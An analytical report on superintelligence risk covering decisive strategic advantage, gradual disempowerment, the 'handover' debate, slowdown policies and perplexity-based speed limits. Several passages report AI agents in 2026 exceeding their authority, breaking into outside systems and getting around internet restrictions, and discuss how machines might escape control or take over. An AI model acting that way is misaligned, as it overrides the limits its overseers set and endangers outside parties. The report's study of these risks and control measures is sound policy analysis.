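The first premise is plainly true and the fourth is true by definition, so the argument depends on the other two. The second is only partly right. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time people had brains much like ours but no power over the fate of gorillas as a species. They gained that power after they had farms, firearms and large organised societies. Intelligence was necessary, since gorillas show no sign of inventing any of these, but it took a very long time to produce control. Machines might need much less time, because they can start with the knowledge and tools people have accumulated.

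The third premise omits an advantage that people have over machines but gorillas never had over people. People design the machines and, at least at first, can inspect them, retrain them and cut off their power. To gain control, a machine would also need some way to act on the world.

The argument doesn't require machines to want power over people. Loggers who clear a forest usually want the timber and have nothing against gorillas. A machine that pursued some other goal on a large enough scale could likewise take over land, energy or money that people need.

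### Decisive strategic advantage

A powerful machine would still have rivals, including other machines. Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow complete world domination. He argues that whether anyone gains one depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start.

Suppose one company is six months ahead of its nearest rival when AI makes the leader's research ten times faster. By the time the rival reaches the same point, the leader will have made five years of progress at the old pace. If research never speeds up, the lead remains six months.

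A five-year lead may not be enough to gain control. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it didn't gain control of the Soviet Union. A country can dominate a rival only if it has enough of the better weapon and is willing to use it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a modest lead in intelligence could be enough for control. In the supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It*, they point out that groups of people have often dominated others through fairly small advantages in science, technology and planning. Their example is the Spanish conquistadors, who had much the same brains as the people they conquered. But the conquistadors had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox killed many of their opponents. The conquest therefore shows that a small group can win control by exploiting existing conflicts, as a machine might by working with some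 people against others, but it is weaker evidence of what intelligence can do alone.

Part of the disagreement is about how long any lead would last. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the arguments that guests on Lex Fridman's podcast made about AI risk, and two people checked the results for a sample of 30 speakers. On existential risk, the optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and rarely disagreed about present facts.

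One of the optimists, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, argued that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. In late 2026, the best public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had similar scores, which supports his argument, but the gap between the companies may be larger if Anthropic's unreleased models are counted.

Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, compared permanent control of a superintelligence to keeping extremely complex software free of bugs for a century. The comparison is a good argument against a guarantee of safety. However, people live with faulty software because they can usually repair the damage. Yampolskiy's conclusion also depends on his premise that one failure could be final, as it would be if a machine gained a decisive strategic advantage.

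### Power from tools and institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the strongest case against the gorilla argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They separate intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have far more power than their distant ancestors, though their brains are much the same. The added power comes from technology and the institutions that organise its use.

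On this view, a future machine should be compared with people who have AI tools, not with people who have only their own brains. People could use those tools for defence. They could also control what each machine may do through restricted access, audits, monitoring and automatic shutdowns, which organisations already use to limit the damage from a dishonest employee or a software fault.

Evidence from chess and human–AI teams counts against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case, because as machines improve, a person with an AI system may do no better than the system alone. But people can keep control of a tool without improving its performance. For example, nobody can help the best chess programs choose a move, but people still decide when to run them. Narayanan and Kapoor's case therefore depends more on people keeping authority over machines, and being able to tell when a machine is misusing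 its access, than on people keeping up intellectually.

They also argue that extra intelligence often adds little. An election, unlike a board game, depends on millions of people's decisions and on outside events that haven't happened yet. If skilled people already predict such outcomes nearly as well as possible, a machine can't do much better, however intelligent it is.

Unpredictability limits planning but doesn't rule out control. A general who can't predict the weather can prepare for both rain and sunshine, and whoever reacts first to a surprise has an advantage. Even if a machine forecast no better than people do, it could still react faster and in more places at once.

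### Two predictions and the evidence from 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor made testable predictions. They wrote that AI would not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans", especially teams with simple automated tools, at "forecasting geopolitical events (say, elections)" or "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

The forecasting prediction already looks doubtful. In 2026, an AI system won one of the seasonal cups run by Metaculus. Entrants in these cups give probabilities for questions about current events over several months, and can update them as news arrives. Metaculus scores entrants on how accurate they are relative to the others, and penalizes overconfidence heavily. For example, if everyone else gives an event a 60% chance and one forecaster gives it 80%, that forecaster gains about 29 points if it happens and loses about 69 if it doesn't.

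The win doesn't quite meet the terms of the prediction. The questions covered more than geopolitics, and the entrants competed individually, so the AI didn't have to beat a trained team that had its own software. Points also add up across questions, which favours an entrant that can follow every story and never gets tired. Luck also affects the result of a single season. A closer test would set the same AI against teams of superforecasters on a long list of elections and conflicts. Still, if people were already near the limit of what anyone could predict, it should have been hard for an AI to come first.

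The best evidence on persuasion is *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), a preprint by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In the study, AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. The donation result is more informative, because people often say they have changed their minds but are unwilling to give money.

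But a donation to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interest. Many donors are glad to have given, and the sums they can afford are small compared with what a fraudster tries to get. The study therefore shows that AI can outperform trained persuaders, which Narayanan and Kapoor's argument gives reason to doubt, but it doesn't test their actual prediction. A direct test would be hard to run ethically, since someone would have to try to harm the participants.

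To gain control, a machine would also have to persuade particular people, such as those who guard a power grid or a weapons system. Organisations can require two people to approve a dangerous action through separate channels, so that persuading one of them isn't enough. LeCun expects people to have AI assistants that block manipulation as a spam filter blocks junk mail. This would work only if the assistants were about as capable as the manipulator and loyal to their users.

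People could give a machine authority because they expected to benefit, and at first they might be right. The machine might therefore not need to persuade anyone to act against their own interest.

### What intelligence can't speed up

A machine may also be limited by having to find out whether its ideas work. Luuk (2026) simulates this process in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. An agent faces 100 possible improvements, some of which become available only after it has made others. It picks an idea, tests it and keeps it if it helps. In some versions, Luuk adds useless ideas, called noise, that the agent has to avoid.

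Luuk represents intelligence by one number, *β*, the chance that the agent picks the best available idea instead of picking at random. If a fraction *r* of the ideas would work, the chance that its next test succeeds is *β* + (1 − *β*)*r*. The table compares a "superintelligent" agent, with *β* = 0.9, and an ordinary one, with *β* = 0.1:

| Share of available ideas that would work | Superintelligent agent's success rate | Ordinary agent's success rate | Ratio |
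|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| 50% | 95% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 10% | 91% | 19% | 4.8 |
| 1% | 90% | 11% | 8.3 |

Intelligence adds little when almost any idea works. It adds more as good ideas become rarer, but the ratio cannot exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9.

In Luuk's simulations, with no noise and 70% of the relevant knowledge available from the start, the superintelligent agent finished only 1.8 times as fast as the ordinary one. When Luuk added noise, in the form of three useless ideas for every real one, the advantage grew to 7.5 times. The superintelligent agent needed 13 steps instead of 12, while the ordinary agent wasted most of its tests. Noise therefore makes intelligence more valuable in this model, up to a maximum advantage of 9 times.

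When each test took 100 times as long, as a laboratory test might compared with one on a computer, the superintelligent agent was still 8.9 times as fast as the ordinary one. But even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time, compared with 9.4 when tests were quick. Compulsory delays did reduce the superintelligent agent's advantage. When ten of the steps required authorisation, its lead with quick tests fell from 8.6 times to 2.8, because it wasted so little time elsewhere that waiting for permission took up much of its total.

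These results depend heavily on the assumptions. The ceiling of 9 comes from giving the ordinary agent a *β* of 0.1, a number nobody has measured for human scientists. When Luuk lowered it to 0.009, the ceiling rose to 100 and the largest advantage in the simulations rose to about 55. In the model, intelligence also affects nothing except which idea comes next. A real scientist with more insight might design a quicker experiment, learn more from each result or discover something by reasoning alone. Luuk calls the model an illustration and says it leaves out reasoning, the reuse of earlier discoveries and competition between rivals, among other things.

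He mainly disputes a takeoff scenario in which a machine gains overwhelming power within minutes or a couple of weeks by inventing new physical technology. His argument is good against that scenario. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012, and they would have needed a particle accelerator however much they thought about it. The argument is less reassuring about slower scenarios, because an agent 8.9 times as fast would get through a decade of trial and error in about 13 months.

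Luuk also makes an exception for computers, where an agent can test an attack almost as quickly as it can think of one. A machine that could gain control entirely through software would avoid laboratory delays, unless the systems it attacked required a person or a physical key to approve important actions. Several times in 2026, AI agents exceeded their authority and broke into outside systems. These incidents show that capable agents can get past the limits people set for a task, but not that the agents wanted lasting power or could have held it against people trying to stop them.

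Luuk agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that control can matter more than intelligence. Luuk's example is a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm with its army and budget. A machine could likewise become powerful because people put it in charge.

### Losing control without a conflict

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control through many small decisions, without any AI system seeking power. They give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. People steer these systems deliberately when they vote, protest or choose what to buy. The systems have also always needed people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers.

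If machines did most of this work, people would lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. A government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would depend less on its citizens' goodwill, as some governments with large oil revenues already do. The problems could reinforce one another. For example, companies run by machines might use their wealth to influence laws, which might then let them replace more people.

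In OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, describes how people could start to lose control to AI systems. He says the essay gives his own views and not necessarily OpenAI's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do the research, negotiate the contracts and decide where to invest. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to stop intervening. When many companies do the same, people lose control of the economy without anyone having decided that they should.

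How quickly companies without human managers gain market share depends on how much they benefit from removing people. Suppose they have a tenth of all sales and grow 10% a year faster than the rest. They would have half after about 23 years. If they grew 50% a year faster, it would take between five and six years, leaving governments little time to notice the trend and agree on a response.

The 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues found that when an AI was better than a person at a task, adding the person usually made the results worse. That could give each manager a reason to let the machine decide alone, even if people would end up with less control than they wanted when every manager did so.

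Ryan Greenblatt, whose forecasts appear above, replied that disempowerment of this kind seems unlikely if developers can cheaply make each AI system do what its user intends. People would then have capable advisers that could warn them about the danger and act on their behalf. People would also own the machines, as shareholders own companies they don't run.

This reply only partly answers Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Good advice doesn't remove the pressure of competition, and a company that keeps its human managers may lose customers even if everyone has heard the warning. Ownership helps only as long as governments protect it, and most people own few shares. But laws can reduce the pressure of competition. Laws against child labour took away the advantage of companies willing to use it, and a law requiring human approval for certain decisions could work the same way, though it would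 be harder to enforce between countries.

Such a rule would have drawbacks, and OpenAI accepts some of them in principle. Its *introducing ai futures* includes the principle that people should keep their individual autonomy in using AI even if this somewhat reduces security and economic growth. It is much less clear whether voters and shareholders would accept large reductions.

People can delegate a decision and still control it. A board of directors leaves most decisions to managers but keeps control because it can recognise failure and replace the managers. People would lose control to machines when they could no longer judge the results, or when taking the decisions back would do too much damage. A country might lose control of its electricity supply in this way long before it lost control of choosing its government.

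### The debate about handover

In autumn 2026, people in the AI industry began to argue openly about whether humanity should give machines control on purpose. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo describes this idea, which its critics call "handoverism", as humanity surviving but entrusting its future to AI. She reports that one employee of a large AI company told her he didn't want this outcome but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and that he preferred it to everyone dying.

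Teslo quotes the case for handing control to AI from an essay by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander would prefer to let a godlike AI choose humanity's direction if people were satisfied that it fully shared their values. Such an AI would presumably see consequences that people missed, so overruling it would usually make things worse by people's own standards.

The argument for handing control to a benevolent AI is weakest on how people could know that it was benevolent. Teslo doubts that anyone could establish this, and she asks when most of humanity would get to consent. A mistake might also be permanent, because a machine with complete control could stop people from regaining it. People would therefore need far more confidence in a machine's values to hand it control than to take its advice, which they can stop doing.

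Nobody knows how common support for handover is. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites an estimate by Teslo that 30–40% of the AI safety community favours it, but this is one person's impression, not a survey result. Ball told a Harvard audience in October that the industry had largely accepted handover in silence, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He added that people shared "the intuition that it is inevitable" but didn't agree that it was good.

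The leaders of the main companies reject handing control to superintelligence. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early November that people should not cede control of the future to it and that this requirement should limit AI progress, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Wang, at Meta, also opposed a "handover" of society later that month.

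Axios reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, replied that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He argued that people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for efficiency, even if an autocrat made better decisions. Williams doubts his sincerity and points to more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with Amodei's other public statements.

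Amodei also distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it do a whole task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is useful, but gradual disempowerment would blur it. If machines did all the work of drafting budgets, planning defences and advising ministers, elected politicians might have the final say without being able to judge what they were approving.

On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system, one that did exactly what they intended, if it went far beyond what they could understand. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they would raise the limits as confidence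 in safety measures grew and as people became more capable. They would also require developers to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold.

People can sometimes trust a result they don't understand, as Lean's check of the Riemann proof showed. But nobody has a comparable tool for checking a tax system or a peace treaty. People may disagree about what counts as a good outcome, and the effects can take decades to appear. Altman and Brockman's concern is strongest for decisions like these.

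OpenAI proposes using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely next tokens, so a lower score is better. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that companies' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses improvements from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity also doesn't measure how far a model is ahead of people, which is what OpenAI wants to limit. The proposal doesn't settle who would enforce the limits.

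Some critics think the companies have rejected handover without finding another way to run a world that contains superintelligence. Mowshowitz argues that every alternative he has seen is either worse or would soon collapse, and that the only good option is not to build superintelligence. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, an OpenAI employee who writes as "roon" gave a reason for pessimism, writing that organisations end up speeding up AI's arrival and giving more of themselves to it, whatever their original goals.

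The investor and writer Michael Parekh is more hopeful. In his newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, he predicts that billions of AI systems will work for the world's eight billion people instead of one system ruling them all (Parekh, 2026). This would prevent a single machine from taking over, but the competitive pressure Ball describes would remain, because people who let their systems act without approval might do better than people who insisted on deciding for themselves.

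The computer scientist Boaz Barak proposes that people use trustworthy AI systems to monitor the others. As Mowshowitz describes the plan, the trustworthy systems would have to stay ahead, so that no misaligned system became capable enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks people will quickly lose control on the current path. His plan would need a cap on how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

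## The decision to build, and what slowing down would change

Barak wants to cap how fast AI improves, and by the end of November 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had also called for limits of some kind, while their companies went on building more capable models. A company can decide when to start training its next model, but how far that decision delays superintelligence depends on its rivals, the supply of chips and how much AI is speeding up its own development.

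### Who says they are building it

In *Governance of Superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then all at OpenAI, used "superintelligence" to mean future AI systems dramatically more capable than AGI. They wanted an international authority that could inspect the largest projects, and suggested that developers might agree to limit how much AI capabilities grow each year. In 2025, Altman described OpenAI as a superintelligence research company before anything else.

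Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, announced in 2024 that it would advance capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. In 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence", AI that each person would direct towards their own goals. Later that year Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would work within set limits and often specialise in one field, such as medicine. A system that outperformed every doctor at diagnosis but did little else would not be a superintelligence as this report defines it.

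Amodei prefers the term "powerful AI". According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he said in June 2026 that it could arrive within one to two years and compared it to "a country of geniuses in a data center". This resembles Bostrom's collective superintelligence, so Anthropic's goal differs from the others mainly in name.

All these companies promise that people will stay in charge. They made these promises before the systems existed, so the promises are weak evidence that anyone will be able to keep them.

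### Whether to go ahead

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), from the non-profit Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it. Hinton and Bengio signed the statement. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress that would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

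The best reason for a ban is that nobody can reliably tell in advance how dangerous a model will be. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulators who reviewed models one at a time would therefore approve dangerous ones. But the same ignorance makes a ban hard to write. Developers often discover what a model can do only after they have built it, so the legal limit would have to be well below superintelligence. Because a machine's abilities are uneven, legislators would also have to decide which ones counted toward that limit.

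Amodei would slow development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI, he says, would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can do these things, so he thinks an extra year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk.

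He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination between governments, including China's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He gives three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely.

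The first reason would disappear if every country paused together. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz therefore wants Amodei to say whether he would support such a pause. Mowshowitz also says Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he thinks he would notice if it couldn't.

Others would rather not commit to a strategy yet. *Maintaining Freedom of Action* (2026), from the American research institute RAND, compares seven strategies and argues that each depends on unresolved assumptions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 473*, lists the main uncertainties: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist, whether countries can restrain themselves, whether one country can gain a decisive lead, and whether governments can suppress rival projects. If the United States committed early and guessed wrong, it might be unable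 to change course.

RAND therefore recommends investing now in monitoring AI projects, verifying agreements and planning for emergencies. These preparations would be useful under almost any policy, but the choice won't stay open indefinitely. If a verification system takes three years to build and AI research becomes automated in two, governments won't have a verified agreement when they need one.

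The case for pressing ahead starts with the harm done by waiting. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If AI would bring more such cures, each year of delay lets people die who would have been saved. Supporters of what RAND calls acceleration also think that restricting AI is more dangerous than building it. They expect competition and rapid trial and error to make AI safe as a by-product of making it useful. Trial and error could plausibly fix faults that appear early and do limited harm, but not a loss of control that people can't reverse.

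Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American dominance.

### What companies have slowed so far

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some reinforcement learning (training through rewards) for its newest models for two weeks. It delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). When another agent got around its internet restrictions in September, OpenAI paused other training and tool use for its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra,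 which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

These interruptions were short. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) was blogging about GPT-6.2 Astra by 17 November, less than 11 weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Anthropic has also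 paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

Anthropic's smaller research projects continue during the delay (Mynavi News, *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期*, 2026), so its overall progress may slip by less than six weeks. Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

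The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September, covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. It is voluntary and has no legal force. Its provisions could make a slowdown easier to verify, but they don't require one.

Amodei now wants binding law. His five principles are risk assessments before a company trains or uses a new frontier model, mandatory outside testing, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI can improve itself, and a power to block models whose safety has not kept up with their capabilities. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agrees with many of these ideas but doubts that Anthropic will fight for them. He says the only federal bill its lobbyists have promoted would have done almost none of this.

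### What a pause changes, and what a slower pace changes

A pause in which everything stops delays every later threshold by the length of the pause. Halving the speed of the whole process also doubles the time between thresholds.

Take the earlier example of two thresholds that are 10 and 40 years away at the old pace, when AI has just doubled that pace and would double it again every year. The table shows when AI would cross each under four policies that begin today:

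| Policy | First threshold | Second threshold | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No slowdown | 2.5 years | 4.3 years | 1.8 years |
| Everything stops for one year | 3.5 years | 5.3 years | 1.8 years |
| The whole process runs at half speed | 5 years | 8.6 years | 3.6 years |
| The pace stays at today's doubled rate | 5 years | 20 years | 15 years |

The time between thresholds matters because it lets people study systems that have crossed the first before they have to deal with systems that have crossed the second. By Amodei's argument about bacteria, a year with the first systems would be more useful than a year without them. A one-year pause would therefore help more just after the first threshold, when it would lengthen the gap to 2.8 years, than before it. But people would have to recognise the threshold as systems crossed it, and Anthropic has admitted that it identified an earlier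 acceleration only afterwards.

The half-speed row assumes that the acceleration slows too, so the pace doubles every two years. If companies halved the pace once but it still doubled each year, both thresholds would be reached only about a year later.

The policy in the last row has the largest effect, even though it doesn't reduce today's pace. The first threshold arrives at the same time as under the half-speed policy, but the second arrives more than 11 years later. If feedback is strong, preventing further acceleration gains far more time than any pause companies have tried so far.

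### Rivals, open models and stored-up hardware

The table treats the world as a single developer. Suppose instead that the leading company is six months ahead and halves its pace, but its closest rival doesn't. The rival catches up after a year and then takes the lead. From then on, the best model in the world is six months behind where it would have been. A company that slows down can therefore delay the frontier by no more than its own lead, unless its rivals also slow down or depend on copying its work.

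Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If so, Anthropic alone could delay the frontier by a few months, and all American companies together could delay it by up to a year. For a longer delay, China would have to slow down too or be held back. Amodei wants both coordination with China and tighter controls on the chips it can buy. He would also limit its remote access to data centres, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

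Even American companies can't simply agree to slow down together, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) advises companies on this problem, and Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support.

Open-weight models are even harder to restrain. A regulator can order a company to stop using a model on its own computers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. If the best open models were six months behind the best closed ones and their developers kept working, the open models would catch up halfway through a one-year pause. People could also improve an older open model without training a new one from scratch.

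Small developers might escape the rules as well. Anthropic's June proposal covered only companies that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. If better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^25 in just over two years. Anthropic accepts that limits based on ability will have to replace limits based on computing power.

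Chips also accumulate while training stops. Suppose computing power normally grows 3.3-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold. If companies stopped all AI research and training for a year but kept installing chips, the added chips would make up for about half of the lost growth in effective compute as soon as training resumed. The pause would delay later thresholds by about six months instead of twelve. If research on algorithms also continued, the delay could be even shorter.

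A long pause might also discourage companies from buying so many chips, which would make the pause more effective. OpenAI said in its September account of research acceleration that computing power may become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks shrink. If so, a stockpile of chips would matter most when machines did most of the research and mainly needed chips for experiments.

The AI Futures Project proposes an international agreement to address these problems. In its scenario *AI 2040*, written as a recommendation, governments delay superintelligence until 2040, AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The countries also accept "mutually assured compute destruction", presumably meaning that each could destroy the others' AI chips if one broke the agreement. The agreement would remove rivals' reason to race, but it would require far more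 trust and verification than the United States and China had achieved by late 2026.

### Limits on the loop itself

A cap on chips reduces how many AI researchers and experiments can run, but each gain in AI ability still adds research labour for the next gain. A limit on using new models for research directly weakens this feedback.

Amodei proposes that a company that trains a much more capable model should wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. The company could use the model for safety work in the meantime, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version.

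A fixed wait has more effect as the loop gets faster. Suppose each generation of models takes 10% less time than the last, starting from six months. A 90-day wait would lengthen the first generation from six months to nine, and the twentieth from about 25 days to 115. No generation could take less than 90 days, which by Ord's argument rules out a vertical asymptote.

A required wait between generations would still allow very fast growth. With a 90-day wait, the loop could run about four times a year, and if each round doubled efficiency, the yearly gain would be 16-fold. A 14-day wait would allow 26 rounds a year, far more than anyone can complete while large training runs take months. Companies could also continue their research during the wait by using the previous model instead of the newest one. They might avoid the rule by making many small improvements, none of which counted as "much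 more capable".

Andrew Yoon of the AI safety group CivAI makes a similar criticism. He says the waiting periods are too short and that nothing in Amodei's proposal would stop AI progress from accelerating dramatically. Whether he is right depends on the fifth principle, the power to block models that pass a capability threshold without matching safeguards. A strict threshold could stop the acceleration, but Amodei doesn't specify any thresholds and would leave an expert agency to set them.

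*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the September paper by 22 researchers, goes further and suggests a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, whatever causes that growth. This policy comes closest to the last row of the table. The paper also proposes requiring companies to report how much of their research is done by AI and to run automated research on isolated computers. Governments would monitor the riskiest experiments and be able to shut them down.

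### Perplexity as a speedometer

A speed limit needs a measure of speed that applies to every company. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, Pachocki makes the case for using perplexity. To calculate it, testers give the model text that it didn't see in training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over all *N* tokens:

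log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*)

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the log-perplexity. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of about 0.69.

OpenAI published its scores on a sample of its own computer code. The middle two columns convert them, assuming natural logarithms:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What appeared at this level |
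|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | 37% | fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | 40% | useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% | not yet known |

Pachocki wants companies to agree on a level that none will cross until they reach a specific safety milestone. His example of such a milestone is a successor to the current method of monitoring a model by reading its written reasoning. He thinks AI could produce a rush of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, too fast for safety research to keep up.

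Perplexity has an advantage over ordinary tests, because models don't reach the top mark within months, as they did on FrontierMath. It also captures gains from better algorithms, which a limit on computing power would miss. But it misses gains made after pretraining, which can be very large. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

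The table is also a poor guide to what a particular limit would prevent. Yudkowsky notes that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which score, and Pachocki doesn't claim to know what will appear at 0.70. Some of any text is unpredictable, so the score can never reach zero. Pachocki expects that as models approach the unknown minimum, smaller improvements in perplexity will correspond to larger gains in intelligence. A limit that looked only slightly beyond the current level could then allow a large jump in intelligence.

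Companies divide text into tokens differently, so their scores would be easier to compare if an independent body tested every model on the same secret text and measured prediction error per character. Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* adds that other companies' scores are not available and that it is unclear whether Anthropic or the developers of open-weight models would accept a cap.
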